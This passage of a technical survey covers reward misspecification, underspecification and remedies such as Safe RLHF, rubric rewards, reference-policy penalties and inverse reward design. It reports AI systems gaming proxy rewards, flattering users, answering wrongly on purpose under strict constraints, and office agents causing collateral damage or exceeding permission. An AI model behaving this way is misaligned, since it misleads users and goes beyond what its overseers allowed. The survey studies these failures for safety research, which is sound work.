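| MRI reconstruction | Average match to a complete scan | Small lesions and other true details | Diluted, or undetermined by the data | Radiologists judging a contest | Unknown |
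| Question answering | Correct answers | Honest confidence | Left to earlier habits; admissions of ignorance traded for points | Researchers with the answer key | About 1 point of accuracy, or nearly all of it on one dataset if the term weighs too much |
| Generated code | Functional tests | Security | Left to chance and habit | Researchers who attacked the programs | None seen, but the training also taught general coding |
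| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including users' ratings | Candour | Broken correlation | OpenAI, after release | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned assistants | Match to new example answers | Refusal of dangerous requests | Eroded by later training | Outside researchers | 0.6 to 4.3 points on the new task |
| Robots in grid worlds | Task reward | Vases, boxes and other objects | Traded for time | Researchers who had planted the hazards | Lower reward on one of four SafeLife tasks |
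| Office agents | The requested result | Everything else staying the same | Unknown | Researchers who checked the logs | 13 to 17 points of task success when told to ask first |

Some of these assignments are judgement calls. The feed also fits the broken-correlation route, since people reply to posts they dislike. The GPT-4o entry relies on OpenAI's own explanation.

In every row, somebody found the problem by measuring the property separately from the score, so the table is a biased sample. It leaves out problems that nobody looked for, and it underrepresents properties that training did not harm, because researchers have less reason to write about those.

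### Properties left to chance

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently in use. The standard account, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), compares this to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for preferring one.

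They contrast this with faults built into the training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so any copy of the network that scored well should have learned to use it. To tell the two kinds of fault apart, one can train several copies that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. If a fault comes from underspecification, some copies will have it and others won't.

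D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in this way. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. But chance explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy, since every copy lost most of its accuracy.

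They also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On a type of camera absent from the training data, performance varied more from copy to copy than on the standard test. This difference was statistically significant even after they accounted for the new camera's smaller sample (287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test). Two copies gave risk estimates that were about equally well calibrated on four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one.

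In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) examined what this means for individual patients. They trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five kinds of medical image. Only two of the 1,000 networks were statistically significantly less accurate than the best of their group. Yet copies often gave different predictions for the same image. The 50 copies were not unanimous on 1.2% of images for one design that classified blood cells, and on 50% for one that classified breast ultrasounds.

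The second figure counts a disagreement even when only one of the 50 copies differs, so it does not mean that two copies would disagree half the time. The copies also varied in quality. Accuracy differed by up to 16% within one group of ultrasound networks, so the tests were probably too small to separate good copies from bad ones.

A model's internal workings can also vary by chance without affecting its score. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Each model then learned a new task, estimating the angle between two lines that joined cities. Each training example used cities either all from the Americas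 or all from elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two.

The models' success on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing models by their original loss would not have helped find the best ones, since the 27 with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 most successful, about as many as a random choice would. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to match a good one's internal activity, their success rose to about 28%, but training them to match its outputs did not improve it. The models and their world are artificial, though copying internal activity also helped in two real language models, the larger with 410 million parameters.

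Retraining with new random seeds can help distinguish a property left to chance from one that training drives down. If the property is left to chance, a developer can train several copies, measure the property in each and keep the best one without accepting a lower score. If training drives it down, nearly every copy will lose it, just as every well-trained copy of the robot in the opening example would break the vase. More training will usually make the problem worse.

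Security does not fit neatly into either group. The functional reward does not depend on it, yet all 42 programs in Li and colleagues' experiment lacked the same defence against forged replies. If the omission were random, some programs would probably have included the defence. The models more likely shared a tendency to omit it, so training another copy would not have fixed the fault.

### How rare a safe proxy is

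Users would be safe from a proxy if raising it could never make things worse by their own standards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the total proxy reward expected from policy $\pi$, and $J_T(\pi)$ the total true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

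$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_T(\pi) < J_T(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy is hackable because the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, a higher proxy score never means a worse result for the owner, so the proxy is not hackable, although the robot still has no reason to clean the kitchen.

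This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.6 to 0.5, even though the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same is true if only policies that score close to the maximum are allowed, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. But if the list of policies is finite and they do not all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward.

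Generated code shows why the set of policies matters. *PRECEPT* (2026), a paper on making coding agents more secure, counts a program as a success only if it passes both functional and security tests. If programs are judged one at a time, a reward for function alone is unhackable by this standard, because a program that doesn't work is never a success. But training adjusts the probabilities of many programs. A model whose programs always work but are never secure gets an average functional reward of 1 and a success rate of 0. A model whose programs work 95% of the time, and are secure whenever they work, gets a lower reward of 0.95 but a success rate of 95%.

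Unlike the theorem on unmentioned attributes, this result does not assume that properties compete for a resource. Its conclusion is also weaker, because it shows only that a bad exchange exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since a trivial reversal counts as much as a disastrous one. A proxy for washing dishes is also hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy. They note that *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found hacking in five of its nine test settings, so even deliberately faulty rewards often did not lead to hacking.

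*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy from which training starts, such as typical human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. If the proxy in the earlier recommender example met the first condition, stopping at a proxy value of 12 would not count as hacking, because utility had risen from 18 to 19.5, but stopping at 14 would, because utility was 16, below the starting 18.

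### Where the objective has been tested as a cause

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change the objective and hold everything else fixed. Damani and colleagues came close to this for confidence, and Qi, Panda and colleagues did it for refusals by training on the same examples with and without protection for the opening words. The grid-world researchers could switch an impact penalty on and off. For code, Le and colleagues used the same training settings to compare six rewards that differed only in their security part. They graded the results on 164 tasks held back from training, with tests that no reward had used.

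These experiments show that adding a property to the objective can protect it, but not all of them show that leaving it out caused the original loss. The evidence that omission was the cause is good for the grid-world robots and for refusals, which models had before fine-tuning and often lost during it. The evidence is weaker for confidence, since the models were overconfident from the start, and weaker still for code, where nobody has isolated the effect of training on functional tests alone.

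The feed experiments randomly assigned people to different rankings, so they are good evidence of how a ranking affects its readers, but they did not retrain the ranking system on a new objective. The link between the training objective and the side effects is an inference for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and for office agents, because *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested finished models.

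The MRI case depends mostly on arithmetic by Mai and colleagues, which shows that an erased lesion can go unrecorded but does not show that this is common.

Many of the comparisons also have too few training runs to rule out luck. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds to the usual uncertainty from a finite test set:

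$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2,$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. If each is 1 percentage point, as in several medical imaging studies, then even an infinitely large test leaves a standard error of 1.4 points. A method that scores 1 point higher in a single run would have about a 24% chance of being the worse one. By the same calculation, the lead would have to be about 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%.

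The 1-point figure comes from small medical datasets and may not apply elsewhere. If it did apply to Damani and colleagues' models, the 0.9-point drop in accuracy that seemed to come from the Brier term could easily be due to chance. The large effects, such as the fall in harmful replies when openings were protected, are much less likely to be due to chance.

### Whether more capable models lose less

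Greater capability should help when a system fails because the task is hard. A better MRI network could render faint lesions more accurately, and a better programmer might satisfy both kinds of test. But greater capability can't recover data that the scanner never collected, and it may do harm where a system can raise its score by sacrificing the omitted property, since a more capable system is better at finding ways to do that.

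Lockfisch and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they compared a small network with one almost four times as large. On the two kinds of image where the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three kinds, accuracy and agreement barely changed. The greater agreement seems to come from higher accuracy, not from size itself.

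Among office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 caused collateral damage in 7.5% of runs and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 17.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5.5% and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash in 12.4%. But Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage slightly more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13.4% of runs compared with 12.4%. Task success was a poor predictor of collateral damage, since Gemini 3 Flash achieved the goal more often than any other model and GPT-5.4-mini slightly more often than GPT-5.4.

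The SusVibes results showed that security has improved more slowly than programming ability. Current agents also struggle when security is the task itself. *SecProbe* (2026) tested them on 353 tasks that involved finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Capability made a large difference, with the best agent leading the weakest by nearly 20 points, but no agent fully succeeded on more than 30% of the tasks.

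The least encouraging evidence concerns agents that exceed their permission. VeriHarm-Bench and the AI Security Institute's simulations with GPT-6 Astra suggest that stronger models are not reliably more careful. This may be partly because a model that persists with difficult tasks, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, has more chances to go beyond what the user allowed.

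## General methods for protecting properties the objective omits

Many of the repairs described so far suit only one kind of system, such as lesion-weighted losses for scans. Other methods apply more widely, and the choice among them depends mainly on how much the designer knows about the missing property. If designers can measure the property, they can set a limit on it. If they can only describe it, they can have a language model check answers against the description. If they have not thought of it, they need indirect protection, such as keeping the system close to its earlier behaviour.

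### Setting a limit instead of a weight

The simplest way to add a measurable property to the objective is to subtract a penalty with a fixed weight, as the Brier term and impact penalties do, but the designer then has to find the right weight. With a *constraint*, the designer instead sets the most harm they will accept, and training optimizes reward within that limit.

The formal version is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the total reward expected from policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected cost, the problem with one limit $d$ is

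$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Training usually handles the limit through a penalty whose weight changes. The policy maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $\lambda$ is called the *Lagrange multiplier*. At intervals, the program measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

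The weight rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while the policy is strictly within it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose an assistant that gives harmful replies to $x$% of requests earns a helpfulness score of $20x - x^2$, for $x$ up to 10, because a more cautious assistant also refuses some useful requests. The limit is 2% and $\eta$ is 1. For a given $\lambda$, the best choice is $x = 10 - \lambda/2$, so training proceeds as follows:

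| Round | Weight λ | Harmful replies | Helpfulness | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 100 | +8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6% | 84 | +4 |
| 3 | 12 | 4% | 64 | +2 |
| 4 | 14 | 3% | 51 | +1 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5% | 43.75 | +0.5 |

The multiplier approaches 16, at which 2% of replies are harmful. A fixed weight of 16 would have given the same result, if the designer had known to choose it. But if a new reward model doubled every helpfulness score, the fixed weight would let 6% of replies be harmful, while the multiplier would rise to 32 and bring the rate back to 2%.

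A constraint can also cause problems if it is too strict. If a model cannot meet a limit on the Brier penalty while trying to answer correctly, the multiplier will rise above 1, and the model can then score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to chat assistants. Someone who asks how to become a serial killer might get a detailed answer, which is more helpful, or a refusal, which is safer. A rater who has to pick one winner must weigh helpfulness against safety. In *Safe RLHF*, raters instead ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

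A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings. A separate *cost model* learned the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, giving harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Training then raised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label, which supports modelling them separately. Raters also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

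After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Its Elo ratings, which summarise pairwise comparisons by human judges, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the new model's answers to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The original model had plenty of room to improve on both measures, and the researchers wrote or collected the test requests themselves.

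They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both goals, but less than the changing multiplier did. GPT-4 judged this comparison.

The main weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost across answers. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to satisfy it, but this was hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. The cost model is also a proxy, and it classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers correctly, depending on the round. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method also takes a lot of computation because it requires training three models: the reward model, the cost model and the assistant.

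Later methods are meant to fix these problems. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence statistical guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the assistant's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost while the assistant writes its answer. All of these methods still need somebody to define the harm and supply a way to score it.

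### Rewards from written criteria

No program can directly measure whether medical advice is thorough and sensible, but a doctor can list what a good answer should contain. Such a list of criteria is called a *rubric*. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same with science questions. For each question, a stronger language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, which GPT-4o-mini judged against the criteria. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met:

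$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_j$ were 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

Training on the single rating worked best. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, it led to scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on ratings given without a rubric. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so the HealthBench gain may partly reflect answers that suited that judge.

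A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The HealthBench score was 23.9% with plain ratings, 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric based on a reference answer. Showing the judge the reference answer, without a rubric, therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each.

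A weighted sum also lets easy criteria make up for a serious failure, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has four criteria: advise emergency care (essential), mention risk factors (important), use headings (optional) and avoid misinformation (pitfall). An answer that meets the first three but contains a false claim scores $2.0/2.9 = 0.69$. An accurate answer that meets only the first and last scores $1.9/2.9 = 0.66$, so training favours the inaccurate one. The paper discusses grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit for them only if it meets them all. Grouping the emergency care and misinformation criteria lowers the inaccurate answer's score to 0.34.

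### What rubrics leave out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. To study the mistakes, they trained models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then measured how many of the criteria each judge newly credited were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models. The rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The most common mistake was to give full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one.

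Training with a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric omitted. The panel preferred the medical model trained with that judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

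Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could mislead, so adding material usually raised the score. The researchers did not test whether adding more negative criteria would help, and they ran each training set-up only once. The judges were language models, so human readers might have disliked the longer answers less.

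### Staying close to a reference policy

If nobody has identified the missing property, the designer can penalise departures from a *reference policy*, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The standard penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given request it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the new model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference's. Training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times this amount. No list of properties is needed, but the method assumes that the reference already behaves acceptably.

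The penalty therefore gives little protection against faults that are already common. Suppose the reference flatters users in 40% of its answers, and flattery earns 0.41 more than candour, as in the earlier business-plan example. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{4.1}$, or about 60, so it flatters 98% of the time. If the reference flattered users in only one answer in a million, the same reward would raise the rate to about one in 17,000. The penalty also discourages good answers that the reference would rarely give. It does not directly protect refusals if no training request is harmful, as in the mathematics training described earlier.

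Small changes in action can also add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated diabetes patient treated by a policy whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its actions look similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The paper therefore proposes comparing how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, written $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. It measures the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

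$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence increases much more than the KL divergence when the new policy often visits situations that the reference rarely reaches. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where the reference spends 0.1%, that situation adds about 10 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.46 to the KL divergence.

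If the proxy reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy, and the new policy goes nowhere the reference never goes, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are improvements over the reference, each measured in standard deviations of its own reward. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The designer does not normally know $r$, because calculating it requires the true reward.

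The table gives the true reward in four simulations, where higher (or less negative) is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
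| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In the glucose simulation, only the state-based penalty improved much on the reference. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political consequences of decisions such as lockdowns, that penalty recovered little of the possible improvement. The researchers chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true reward, which a designer could not do. The state-based method also needs an extra network to estimate how far the two distributions differ.

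Penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent for an assistant that gives a single reply, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a reward reflects what its designer wanted in the settings she had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through any lava it encounters.

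*Inverse reward design* asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write the one she did:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}.$$

$V$ is the value, under the supposed true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. $\beta$ reflects how good we assume Alice is at designing rewards. Since the training environment had no lava, Alice was equally likely to choose this written reward whether the true reward severely penalises lava or ignores it.

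The robot then has to plan cautiously. Suppose the short route scores −4, not counting the one square of lava it crosses, and the lava-free detour scores −8. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The short route scores −4 on average, so a robot that maximised the average would take it. In the worst case the short route scores −14, which is lower than the detour's −8, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

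In simulations, the method helped robots avoid lava even when they had no lava sensor, only raw readings that differed between kinds of ground. It worked less well when the written reward depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw readings, which made it harder to infer the possible true rewards and how uncertain they were.

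The method requires information about where the designer expected the robot to work and a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also has to solve many planning problems, which limited the experiments to simple grids. The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. A later paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), describes a method that lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and infers the true reward from all of them.

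### Asking what the user expected

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that there may be no single true reward to recover. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches, and the user is wrong about which one is safe. Any reward that looks right to the user will make the robot press the dangerous switch. The outcome the user expected is still valid, so the robot should try to achieve that.

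Their algorithm starts with a model of how the user thinks the environment works. It finds the states that no optimal plan would visit in that model, which the user may want the robot to avoid, and the states that every optimal plan would visit, which may be goals. It then looks for a plan in the real environment that avoids the first set of states and visits the second. If there is none, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict, for example whether the robot needs to avoid a particular square.

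The researchers tested this on small grids where the user might not know about a moving walkway or might have the wrong map. The algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task and grid size, and took at most about four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

These results depend on the algorithm having an exact model of the user's beliefs. The answers also came from the simulation's records, so they were always correct. Real users might misunderstand a question or be unable to judge a state they had never considered.

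### Whether a longer list repeats the mistake

One objection to adding properties one at a time is that the new list will also be incomplete. *Correlated Proxies* makes this point about constraints, which shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing limits and weights. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies even to a long list if it omits a single attribute. In practice, answers in the rubric experiments got worse in ways that long lists of criteria barely covered.

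An incomplete list of protected properties can still prevent the harms it covers. Developers already know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals and that working code can be insecure, so they have little reason to leave these problems out just because they cannot list everything. Incompleteness is a more serious problem when listed and unlisted properties compete, because a limit on one harm may then push the system towards another that nobody is measuring.

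Designers can also revise the list as failures appear, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed updating the proxy at intervals. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses errors in the model's answers to revise and reweight criteria during training, while keeping the original rubric's intended requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects before training starts. Revision can only respond to failures that a person or program recognises, and it comes too late if the harm cannot be undone.

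The objection still partly applies to the methods for unknown properties. A reference policy may already have the fault, inverse reward design needs a suitable set of possible rewards, and expectation alignment needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs. With these methods, however, the designer does not have to predict each harm. Alice needs to record where she expected her robot to work, which is easier than listing everything it might meet elsewhere.
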